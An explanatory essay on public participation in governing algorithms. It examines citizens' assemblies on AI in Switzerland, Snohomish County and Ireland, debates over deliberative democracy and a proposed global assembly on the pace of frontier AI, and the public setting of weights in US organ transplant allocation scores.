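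The lottery only includes people who are willing to take part. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey about AI, 177 were willing to attend all four days, or 2.5% of those who got the letter. The organisers drew the 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would roughly match the region on traits such as age, sex and education. About 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the survey and 37.5% of the final 40.

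Such adjustments work only for measured characteristics. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who didn't feel familiar with AI. If so, the lottery missed some of the people an assembly most needs in order to speak for a public that doesn't understand these systems. A lottery can also miss small groups by chance. If a fraud system has wrongly accused 2% of residents, a random group of 40 has about a 45% chance of including none of them.

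The choice of experts may matter more than either of these. The Swiss members learned the basics of AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which also hosted and partly funded the assembly. They later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped build. This doesn't show that the hosts steered them. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57% of people in the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But people who have just learned about a subject can't easily notice what their teachers left out.

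Facilitators run the discussions, decide how much time each topic gets, and help merge similar ideas. They can obscure a proposal by merging it into a vaguer one. The Swiss facilitators made their final edits on a large screen so members could check the wording.

The voting rule also affects the result. A simple majority lets 21 members overrule 19, while a high threshold lets a few members block a proposal, which leaves the decision to officials. Some assemblies record dissent separately. In Boulder, Colorado, an assembly on walkable neighbourhoods gave the city 15 majority recommendations and a minority report on one issue.

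Finally, the authority decides what to do with the advice. President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that the proposals of a 150-member climate convention would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He immediately rejected three, and the government weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

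### Snohomish County, 2026

The council of Snohomish County, an area of about 870,000 residents north of Seattle, voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use a citizens' assembly, according to the Everett Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Two councillors, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, suggested the county's own use of AI as the subject. Nehring thought it would be less polarising than most subjects. Reporters had also found that officials in two nearby cities were using ChatGPT for tasks such as answering residents' emails and drafting policy.

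Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the Snohomish County assembly with money from five foundations. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* states the question as how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". This wording assumes that the county should use it. Some members arrived wanting the county to use no AI, and one of them, Hillary Moralez, came to accept that this was "completely not an option".

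The organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. They used a lottery tool to select a group of 40 residents that resembled the county in age, gender, race and geography, and offered each $500 for about 40 hours of work. Accounts of the assembly give its size as either 40 or 29. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* explains that Civic Genius recruited 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 helped to form the final recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for an event in November 2026, still says that 40 residents deliberated. The loss of 11 people matters because those who left may have differed from those who stayed, for example by having less flexible jobs.

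The members met over three weekends in May and June. Their speakers included academics from two universities, a city councillor who also works for Dell, a former prime minister of Norway, and Al Hleileh, who runs Civic Marketplace, a government procurement company that also supported Barrett and Greene's account of the assembly. Members saw a list of AI tools that the county already used, such as licence plate readers and a program called Cora that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. One member wondered aloud why they were there if the county was already using these tools.

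No county employee spoke to the assembly members, though several members wanted to question the people they were writing rules for. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, Nehring had recommended sending IT staff. The county's communications director said the executive had kept staff away to protect the process's independence. Officials could have influenced the members, but they could also have told them how often Cora's suggestions were wrong. The Danish panels questioned experts in public and then wrote their reports without them, which protects independence with less loss of information.

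#### The error limit

The members came closest to setting an objective when they considered limits on error rates. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

Neither limit would have protected people very well. Because fraud is rare, setting A in the benefits example would meet both limits, and so would a system that flagged nobody. Using a single limit for all systems is also a problem because a 5% error rate may be fine for a program that sorts emails but terrible for one that ranks emergency calls.

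Members seem to have partly understood this. Hleileh recalled that they wanted to know whether a system could be wrong "specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate". A statistician could have turned that worry into two limits, one on wrong flags and another on missed cases. Journalists' accounts of the final recommendations mention accuracy audits but no numerical limit.

#### The 80% rule

On the last day, the members voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed 80% support, which is 24 votes if all 29 members voted, so six people could block any recommendation. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed. One that failed would have had the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It received 79%, or 23 of 29 votes, one too few to pass.

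The rule makes it hard to dismiss the recommendations as the work of a faction, but it also favours uncontroversial ones. If 70% of residents would support a proposal after the same preparation, a randomly drawn assembly of 29 would pass it only about 9% of the time. With 90% support, it would pass about 94% of the time. The members made no formal recommendation on replacing staff, which is probably the decision that matters most to county workers. The report did include proposals that got more than half the votes, describing them as having "broad support", so the council can still read them.

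#### Complaints about scope, and the council's response

Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI largely because of its environmental effects, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from that subject. Jillian Youngblood, the head of Civic Genius, replied that they had to keep to the question and to what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them to the report as an appendix. *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) reports that later in June the council paused data centre development for at least six months. The pause shows that data centres were well within the county's power, though nothing suggests that the assembly prompted it.

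The council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). The original plan was for the council to hold hearings and then say which proposals it would adopt, which it wouldn't, and why. There seem to be no reports since then of such a reply, or of any recommendation becoming county policy. Mead had warned that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but said filing the recommendations away would be a disappointment (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). Five months is a short time for a county to write an ordinance, but it is long enough for the council to explain which ideas it has ruled out.

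### Objectives and safeguards

Assemblies on AI have mostly recommended ways to supervise AI systems, disclose their use or correct their mistakes. They have said much less about what objectives those systems should have.

Journalists described about ten of the 35 recommendations from Snohomish County. Seven are safeguards. They would have the county disclose AI-written emails, tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, publish a data safety plan, give people legal recourse if their data leaks, check harmful decisions by hand and allow appeals, audit riskier systems more often, and create an oversight board. Two concern whether to use AI at all, including the only unanimous recommendation, which is to use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. The tenth requires a person to make every final decision, which is a constraint and so part of a system's objective. But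 none of the ten specifies what any system should look for or which errors it should try hardest to avoid.

The Swiss report gives a total of 20 proposals but lists 19. By a rough count, eight of the 19 would create safeguards, such as an audit body, a federal AI office, stronger copyright and a label for work made by humans. One of these safeguards, a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work, would restrict how developers build their systems. The other eleven proposals deal with research, education, jobs and social life, and include more money for sports clubs and theatres. None of the 19 sets a target, a weight or a threshold.

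In Ireland, a jury of 24 people considered AI in health care between September and December 2024. IPPOSI, which brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised it. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jury made 25 recommendations, including a regulator that could license and penalise users of AI, a separate commissioner to handle complaints, and contingency plans for system failures. The jury's guiding belief was that AI should work alongside humans and never replace them.

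| | Snohomish County | French-speaking Switzerland | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The county's use of AI | AI in general | AI in health care |
| Members | 29, from 40 recruited | 40 | 24 |
| Organiser | A democracy nonprofit | A university's AI centre | A patients, science and industry platform |
| Output | 35 recommendations | 20 proposals by the organisers' count | 25 recommendations |
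| Addressed to | County council | Politicians and society | Ministers for health and enterprise |

The questions people were asked probably explain most of this pattern. People who are asked about AI in general can't choose a threshold, because they haven't been shown a system that has one. The juries in Manchester and Coventry compared particular systems and accuracy levels, and made specific choices within a week. Safeguards are still worth having, since audits and appeals are how people discover that a threshold is hurting them. But Snohomish County could adopt all seven safeguards without changing any vendor's default setting.

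### What deliberation changes

Much of the measured evidence comes from deliberative polls. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants don't write recommendations. A deliberative poll in 2000 brought together 364 Danes to discuss whether Denmark should join the euro. Vibeke Normann Andersen and Kasper Møller Hansen found that participants learned about the subject and became better at giving reasons for their opinions, but that some people dominated the discussions.

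Participants' opinions can change a great deal. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend and compared them with a control group who stayed at home. Among Republicans at the event, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. The Swiss members, on average, viewed AI more favourably by the end of their assembly, but there was no control group, so it is impossible to tell whether the change was due to the evidence, the other members or spending four days at an AI centre.

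Experts may have more influence than the discussions do. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed 12 members of an Australian jury considering the future of a disputed rainforest road. The jurors' opinions changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal deliberation that followed. One small jury is limited evidence, but if the result is typical, whoever chooses the speakers has more power than whoever chairs the debate. No one seems to have published a test of what the Snohomish members knew before and after the assembly. FIDE North America, which promotes assemblies, is evaluating the process, but it also advised on the design.

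The OECD's large 2020 review of deliberative processes had implementation data for only 55 of them. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of these cases, and none in six cases. The true rate is probably lower, because a government that ignored an assembly has little reason to keep records of it. Joan Font and colleagues tracked more than 500 proposals from various kinds of public participation in Spanish municipalities, and found that cheap proposals that didn't challenge existing policy were the most likely to be adopted. A high rate of adoption may therefore mean only that people asked for things officials were happy to do.

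### Blind deference and trusted proxies

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the most serious objection to giving assemblies power. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues that because deliberation changes people's minds, as it is meant to, an assembly's members may end up disagreeing with the rest of the public. If their conclusions became law, everyone else would have to defer blindly, obeying rules they hadn't had the chance to consider and might disagree with. Voters couldn't remove the members for making such rules, as they can politicians, because the assembly would already have disbanded.

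Supporters reply that the members are people like everyone else. Lafont answers that this doesn't help an individual citizen, because the members usually disagree. Suppose an assembly votes 80% to 20% for a stricter fraud threshold. Someone who knew only that they lived in the county could assume an 80% chance that they would have ended up in the majority. But a seasonal worker whose dates never match the employer's has good reason to think their own chance is much lower. That worker can't learn from the vote total how members with similar lives voted.

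The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren had offered a more favourable view in *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems* (2012). They point out that nobody can study every issue, so citizens have to trust somebody on most of them and need good reasons for choosing whom. Politicians want to be re-elected and interest groups want something for their members, whereas people chosen by lottery have no career to protect and have spent weeks on the evidence. Voters can therefore consult an assembly as a trusted proxy before making up their own minds. MacKenzie and Warren also suggest that assemblies can help policymakers with new subjects by showing how the public may react once it has thought about them.

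British Columbia provides some evidence for the trusted proxy. In 2004 an assembly of 160 residents studied electoral systems for most of a year and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. The proposal went to a referendum in 2005. Fred Cutler and colleagues found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, partly because they saw its members as ordinary people who had studied the question. Ralph Nader's endorsement gave Californians the same kind of shortcut. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote but needed 60%. In a second referendum four years later, when the assembly had faded from memory somewhat, it won only 39%.

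The two views conflict less than they appear to. Lafont's objection is strongest when an assembly makes binding decisions, and she welcomes assemblies that inform public debate or challenge officials. Voters in British Columbia could ignore the assembly, and nearly half did. Even so, a voter who uses an assembly as a cue needs to know more than its conclusion. A minority report, or a breakdown of the vote by age and income, would let the seasonal worker see whether people in the same position had agreed.

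In Snohomish County, the councillors may be the ones at risk of deferring blindly. Mead said that the members probably know more about AI than any of the councillors who will vote on their proposals, and that most elected officials know little about how government uses it. But the council must decide in public and face voters afterwards, so it remains accountable.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

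The political scientist Hélène Landemore wants assemblies to take on much larger questions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay she wrote with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the most powerful models should be developed at a more careful pace. The essay argues that they can't simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear the other would use the pause to get ahead.

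Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above two-thirds, so more trust can end the race. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better at every value of *q*, and more trust would not end the race.

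On the stag-hunt view, each side needs proof that the other is keeping its word, and a witness both trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators see inside their systems. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own risk limits.

An assembly could plausibly set those limits, because how much risk to accept is a question of values. It is less clear that it could be the witness. Inspecting a training run requires specialists, so the members would have to rely on inspectors, and each government would ask who had chosen those inspectors. A government could also pressure members who live under it. Lafont's objection is also stronger here, because no worldwide electorate or parliament could reject the assembly's conclusions. A first attempt at a global assembly, with 100 members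 chosen by lottery, addressed climate change in 2021 but had little visible effect on the negotiations.

Other campaigners are starting on a smaller scale. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* describes an effort to build local assemblies and global deliberation into international talks on AI. The effort's supporters spent September 2026 designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

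### Random samples and organised publics

Some political scientists think that assemblies are the wrong institution to build. They follow the philosopher John Dewey, who held that a public forms when people recognise that a problem affects them and act together to solve it. On this view, people form their political opinions in unions, churches, parties and campaigns more than by weighing evidence on their own. These groups also last, so one that loses this year expects to meet the same opponents again and has a reason to accept the result and bargain. Assembly members can't bargain this way because they represent nobody and disband after the vote.

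Lasting groups can also put pressure on officials. In Minnesota, ISAIAH, a coalition of mosques, churches, childcare centres and student groups, helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a majority of one in the state senate. The Dutch parents' allies kept up the pressure for years, which an assembly that met for three weekends could not have done.

But organised groups leave out people who are hard to organise, such as Robodebt's scattered victims. People with time to attend public meetings tend to be older homeowners, according to a facilitator in Snohomish County who used to collect residents' views on planning. Lasting membership doesn't guarantee influence either, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found when the city went ahead with its pilot. An assembly is probably most useful to organised groups as an ally. A claimants' association that opposed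 a fraud threshold would have a stronger case if 80% of a random sample had rejected it too.

The Snohomish members seem to have recognised that somebody had to continue their work. Their oversight board would include technical experts, residents and county employees, and it would sort systems by risk and plan how to audit them. It would have the expertise and permanence that the assembly lacked, though whoever appointed its members would gain a good deal of control over it.

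### Which tasks suit an assembly

Assemblies are slow. In Snohomish County, almost a year passed between the vote to hold one and its final recommendations. This makes them a poor way to find out why a system has failed or to decide whether to shut it down immediately. That work also takes specialists and may involve security weaknesses that nobody should share with a large group. An assembly could still decide in advance when officials must shut a system down, so that they can act quickly within limits the public has considered.

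Citizens' assemblies are better suited to choosing between harms before a system starts. A benefits agency could show 40 people two possible settings for a fraud-detection system, let them hear from claimants, investigators and statisticians who disagree, and ask how many honest people it may investigate for each extra fraud it catches. An auditor could then check the agency's results against that number. A year later, the same people or a new group could judge whether the agency had kept to the limit and, if not, whether its reasons were good enough. This review would bring the assembly closer to holding the agency accountable, provided that a legislature or court was prepared to impose consequences.

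No government could hold an assembly for every system. American federal agencies alone report 445 high-impact uses of AI, and a 40-member assembly for each would require nearly 18,000 members. It makes more sense to hold a few assemblies on decisions that recur across many systems, such as how long an agency may stop someone's payments while it investigates them. Officials would still choose the topics. Denmark addressed this problem by letting the panel write its own questions. An assembly on fraud detection could then ask why the agency wants to score everyone at all.

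## Setting a score's weights in public: organ transplants in the United States

Assemblies on AI have rarely chosen a weight, but Americans have argued in public for decades about the rules for who gets a donated organ. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress created in 1984, keeps the national waiting lists and writes the rules for matching organs to patients. Its members include transplant hospitals and the regional organisations that recover organs from donors. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. When an organ becomes available, a computer ranks the compatible patients, and the hospitals treating them receive offers in that order.

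The ranking comes from an explicit scoring rule that people wrote, rather than from a model that learned its weights from data. Statistical models do estimate some of the inputs, such as how long a patient would survive after a transplant, but anyone can look up how many points that estimate is worth. The network can also simulate a proposed rule on records of past patients and donors before adopting it, and a separate registry tracks the results. Patients have doctors and charities to speak up for them. These advantages make organ allocation a more favourable case for public control than Michigan's fraud software, which had few of them.

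### Ten years of argument over kidneys

In 2004 the network began a full review of its kidney rules, which relied mainly on waiting time. That measure is easy to understand, but it does not account for how long a kidney will last or how long its recipient will live. A 25-year-old might get an elderly donor's kidney and need another within ten years, while a 75-year-old might die with a kidney that could have worked for decades longer.

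The kidney committee first proposed a measure called life years from transplant, or LYFT. It estimated how much longer a patient would live with a particular kidney than on dialysis. Suppose a transplant would give a 30-year-old woman 15 extra years and a 65-year-old man five. LYFT would favour the woman because she would gain more years from the same kidney. The man could object that he has as much right to his five years as she has to her 15.

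*Voices in the Code* (Robinson, 2022) tells the history of the kidney rules. The committee presented LYFT at a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, and Clive Grawe, a middle-aged kidney patient, objected to what it would do to people like him. Other critics thought the formula was too complicated, or its predictions too uncertain, to decide who should live. The committee never overcame the charge of age discrimination and eventually gave up LYFT.

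In 2011 the committee published a simpler plan. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest would go first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. For the other kidneys, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would have priority. Federal officials doubted that the age bands complied with the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, so the committee dropped them. It still matched the best kidneys to the patients with the longest expected survival, so age continued to affect who got those kidneys, but only as part of a medical prediction that also included diabetes, earlier transplants and time on dialysis.

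The board approved the new rules in 2013, and they took effect in December 2014. One change, unrelated to longevity, counted patients' waiting time from the day they started dialysis, even if they joined the list years later. Black patients were more likely to have joined the list late, and their share of transplants rose after the change. So did the share going to patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys.

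### Robinson's and Weimer's lessons

Robinson draws lessons for other algorithms from four practices in the kidney case: participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. Forecasting may be the easiest to overlook. Few patients could have checked the statistics behind LYFT, but a forecast of how many transplants each age group would receive gave them the information they needed to object. They could argue about a rule's effects before it harmed anyone, a chance Robodebt's victims never had.

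Participation was slow and expensive, and the people with the time and confidence to attend meetings were not typical patients. They helped block a proposal that many experts favoured, but experts still wrote the replacement. Robinson also warns that a debate about a score can distract people from unfairness elsewhere, such as in which patients doctors refer for a transplant, since patients without a referral never get a score.

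A later discovery supports that warning. Laboratories commonly estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted Black patients' results upwards. This made them seem healthier than white patients with the same blood test result, so they began earning waiting time later. The network banned the adjustment in 2022 and then made hospitals correct their records. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time. The formula had been in use throughout the ten years of public argument about the kidney rules.

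The political scientist David Weimer argues in *The Puzzle of Private Rulemaking* (2006) and the book *Medical Governance* (2010) that having transplant doctors and others with a stake in the results write the rules brings in knowledge that a federal agency lacks. It also lets the rules change often as evidence arrives and spares politicians the blame for deciding who goes without an organ. But hospitals have interests of their own. In the 1990s they fought over whether livers should stay near the donor, and many smaller hospitals wanted to keep them local because they feared losing patients to larger ones. Under this arrangement, the experts choose many of the goals as well as the means, within broad limits that Congress and the health department have set.

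### How pairwise comparisons become weights

The 2014 kidney rules sort patients into classes before ranking them, so a patient just inside a class boundary can rank far above a nearly identical patient just outside it. The network has been planning to replace these classes with a system it calls continuous distribution. Each patient would receive a single total of points for urgency, expected survival, distance from the donor and other factors, and somebody would have to decide how much each factor should count.

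Most people can't say whether urgency should make up 30% or 40% of a score. The network therefore uses the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two characteristics at a time and rate how much more one matters, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). If someone rates urgency over survival at 3, urgency over proximity to the donor at 5, and survival over proximity at 2, the reverse comparisons are ⅓, ⅕ and ½.

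| | Compared with urgency | Compared with survival | Compared with proximity | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Survival | ⅓ | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Proximity | ⅕ | ½ | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

A common way to get weights from such answers is to take the geometric mean of each row, here the cube root of the product of its three numbers. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means, 3.80, gives weights that add up to 1.

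These answers contradict each other slightly. If urgency matters three times as much as survival, and survival twice as much as proximity, urgency should matter six times as much as proximity, but this person said five. The calculated weights are a compromise between the answers. If the person had said six, the weights would have been about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, so a small inconsistency changes the weights only a little.

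More seriously, the method takes a rating of 3 to mean "three times as important". On Saaty's scale, 3 stands for "moderate" importance of one thing over another, and someone who chose it for that reason may not have meant a ratio at all. The answers also depend on how the organisers describe each characteristic, because nobody can sensibly compare "urgency" with "proximity" without knowing how urgent and how near.

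### The 2022 kidney exercise

Between January and March 2022, the network asked the public to make such comparisons, and Larkin (2022) reports the results in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*. Participants compared descriptions of patients, such as someone who could no longer have dialysis and someone a short drive from the donor hospital. Four days after the exercise opened, the organisers clarified that when one patient was a short drive away, participants should assume the other was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. This clarification makes proximity sound more important, and some people may have answered before it was made.

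The exercise had 431 participants. About 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 11% were other transplant, medical or research professionals, 8% worked for the organisations that recover organs, and 6% worked for the laboratories that test compatibility. Patients and relatives made up 10%. The general public and others made up 1%, or about four people.

Participants put medical urgency first and proximity last. Larkin cautions that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and that the overall result leans towards the views of hospital staff. The network therefore also calculated a version that gave the six groups equal weight. This raised the patients' share from a tenth to a sixth, but it also gave the four or so members of the public as much influence as about 280 hospital professionals. Four of the six groups still consist of people who work in or around transplantation. Neither version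 can show what the public would choose. A random sample of residents would have been a better source.

Participants raised objections in their comments that a rating could not record, and a committee reading only the weights would have missed them. One participant rejected the choice between urgency and proximity and wanted officials to "fix the transportation logistics and give the kidneys to those in most need". Another thought that doctors could too easily game a system that prioritized urgent cases.

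The results were advisory. The kidney committee was to consider them alongside its own ratings and the legal requirements, then choose some sets of weights for statisticians to simulate. The public could therefore influence which options the experts examined, and would have another chance to object once the committee published a proposal.

### The score for lungs

Lungs were the first organ to get a composite score, in March 2023. A patient's lawsuit had already changed the lung rules once. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old in New York who needed new lungs, sued the health department because the rules offered lungs to less urgent patients in the donor's district before more urgent patients outside it. Within days the network's leaders replaced the districts with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. The 2023 score replaced the circle with points based on distance,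 so a very urgent patient far away could outrank a less urgent one nearby.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score. But the network had to correct the score within six months. Transplants had fallen among patients with blood type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors, because a change to the blood type rules hurt them more than the simulations had predicted. The correction changed the scale that converts blood type into points but kept the weights the same.

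Another problem, which took longer to become urgent, is that the organisations that recover organs sometimes skip patients to place an organ faster, although they are supposed to follow the order of the list. Officials call this allocation out of sequence. A member of the network's lung committee explained that it is tempting because following the list can be slow. After the first notices, each hospital has an hour to reply, and then half an hour for each patient, so going through 20 patients could take at least 11 hours. With many hospitals near the top of the list, staff also have more people to call and more flights to consider.

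HRSA found that out-of-sequence offers became more common after the 2023 score took effect. According to a meeting summary from OPTN (2025), the board asked the lung committee on 16 October 2025 to look for changes that would simplify logistics and improve compliance, and wanted a proposal by 20 November.

### Five more points for being nearby

At that meeting the board voted 30–2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency, which rewards patients whose hospitals are near the donor, from 10% to 15%. It cut the other weights proportionally, from a combined 90% of the score to 85%. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the old and new weights.

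| Part of the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival for a year without a transplant (less means more urgent) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a match hard to find | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

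No weight fell by more than 1.4 points, but small changes can reverse the order of two patients, for example when one is sicker and the other is closer to the donor.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the other points earned | 60% | 55% |
| Share of the efficiency points earned | 20% | 60% |
| Total before the change | 54 + 2 = 56 | 49.5 + 6 = 55.5 |
| Total after the change | 51 + 3 = 54 | 46.75 + 9 = 55.75 |

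A gets the first offer under the old weights and B gets it under the new ones, though neither patient's health has changed. B overtakes A once the weight on efficiency passes about 11.1%. A layperson can follow this with a calculator and then ask whether saving a flight is worth passing over A.

The board also changed how distance turns into efficiency points, which may matter more than the weight. The lung committee's vice chair explained, in a discussion summarised by OPTN (2025), that every patient within 1,000 nautical miles of the donor had been getting about 70% of these points. The committee later considered a curve that fell to 25% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. With that curve and the new weight, the gap between a patient very close to the donor and one 1,000 nautical miles away would grow from about 3 points to about 11, so someone who heard only that the weight had risen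 by half would badly underestimate the change.

Cutting every other weight in proportion is also a choice about values, even though it looks neutral. One person at the committee's meeting suggested taking the points only from expected survival after a transplant, since that would probably not cause more deaths on the waiting list. In a public comment that OPTN published, Neeraj Sinha wanted the old weights back but proposed that, if the board kept the 15%, it should take all five points from the priority for children. Either option would have protected patients with rare blood types or antibodies better than the board's did, but would have disadvantaged other patients.

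### The case for the change

HRSA argued that a fair ranking is of little use if organisations don't follow it. At a meeting on 17 November, summarised by OPTN (2025), the agency told the committee that out-of-sequence offers had affected one in five organs of all kinds in the previous year, and about 90% of the people on the waiting lists. For lungs, the share was about 15% in 2024. A patient whom an organisation skips may never find out, and the public debate over the weights does not help that patient.

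The agency also had some evidence that the score had contributed to the drop in compliance. The drop was larger in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score had changed allocation a lot, than in the West, where the score had changed it little. HRSA said that rule violations exposed the network to lawsuits, and that the legal bills diverted money from patients. It considered the weights adjustable by design, so the network could act now, watch the results and correct any harm within months.

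The committee's simulations gave this case limited support. With a 15% weight and the steeper curve, lungs would travel about 100 nautical miles less, and the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list would fall from 16 to 14. The number of hospitals was a proxy for complicated logistics, a suspected cause of out-of-sequence offers. Nobody had modelled the offers themselves. One attendee said modelling them wasn't feasible because breaking the rules involves unpredictable human behaviour.

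### The case against it

The lung committee had said from the start that it would not endorse a policy that raised deaths on the waiting list. It treated those deaths as a constraint that no gain in efficiency could outweigh. In the simulations, deaths rose slightly at a weight of 15%, by too little to distinguish from chance, and more clearly at higher weights. Transplants for children and short patients also appeared to fall slightly. Short patients, most of whom are women, already wait longer because they need small lungs.

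Out-of-sequence offers for lungs had fallen sharply that autumn without any change in the rules, possibly because organisations knew that officials were watching. All 12 committee members who voted wanted to leave the score alone while they monitored the trend. Members wanted three to six more months of data, and one suggested enforcing the existing rules instead. When asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting, nine picked the 15% weight with the steeper curve, and three abstained. The board raised the weight to 15% three days later, after hearing that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with any change. According to OPTN (2025), board members discussed whether the fall in out-of-sequence offers would last once the attention faded.

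ISHLT (2026), an international society of heart and lung transplant specialists, strongly opposed the policy. It said nobody had shown that the weight on distance caused out-of-sequence offers, and that lung offers had already returned to their level before the 2023 score. The new weights make a patient's place of residence matter more, and ISHLT pointed to the federal rule that residence should affect access to transplants as little as possible.

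The society noted that out-of-sequence offers of livers and kidneys rose when the network began sharing those organs over wider areas, and concluded that the composite score itself was not the cause. This argument also supports the society's opponents, because if wider sharing is the cause, favouring nearby patients is a reasonable remedy. The national transplant registry's representative on the committee's call agreed that wider sharing and out-of-sequence offers were correlated, but warned that the change could backfire. Hospitals with many short or type O patients would get fewer offers through the list, and might look for lungs outside it to make up the difference.

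The fall in out-of-sequence offers before the vote also makes the policy hard to evaluate. If the rate stays low, HRSA could attribute it to the new weights and the committee to the closer attention. Harm will also be hard to detect. The registry's representative explained that so few patients die on the lung list that a real increase could go unnoticed for a long time, and that some patients would survive the longer wait but reach surgery much sicker. The reassessment within two months that HRSA had suggested to limit the harm would therefore offer less protection than it seemed to.

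The opponents had a strong case on the evidence. The board was changing who gets lungs to solve a problem that was shrinking, and no one had estimated how the change would affect that problem. HRSA's concern about compliance was still legitimate, and waiting could also do harm if organisations went back to skipping patients. But the committee had asked for a delay of only months, and officials could enforce the existing rules in the meantime.

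### An emergency that took half a year

The board used an emergency procedure, which let it act first and ask for comments later. Public comment is supposed to alert affected groups before an agency commits itself, but here commenters could only try to persuade the board to undo a decision. In February 2026 the network's executive committee was still receiving updates on implementing the policy, according to an agenda from OPTN (2026). Sinha argued that a change that took six months to implement couldn't have been an emergency. Based on comments at the board meeting, ISHLT suspected that HRSA's worries about extending composite scores to other organs had influenced the vote.

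Patient groups objected to the procedure as much as to the weights. In a letter of 24 February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other groups asked why the board had overridden its own experts and how it had used the clinical evidence. According to the foundation, the network acknowledged the letter but did not answer it, so the groups resubmitted it in April through a formal channel. They had no power to make the board reply, and by Bovens's definition it had yet to account to them for its conduct.

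The comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation set up a website for comments, and by shortly before the deadline nearly 350 people had used it. Many submitted the same text with a personal paragraph in the middle. One recipient who had lived through their thirties with donated lungs described marrying and travelling. A parent in Oregon wrote that the state has no lung transplant centre, so their daughter's hospital was more than five hours' drive away. The matching letters don't show what the public thinks, but the Oregon parent's paragraph identifies people who may lose from the policy, which a pairwise rating cannot do.

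Doctors raised more technical objections. The two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital wrote that older patients with scarred lungs already lose points for expected survival and often need lungs from far away. They added that hospitals unwilling to fly for lungs can already filter out distant offers, so there is no need to penalise patients at hospitals that are willing. A study by researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, described in the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy, modelled the new weights and found that they affected nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates, and that patients with blood type O lost more priority than others.

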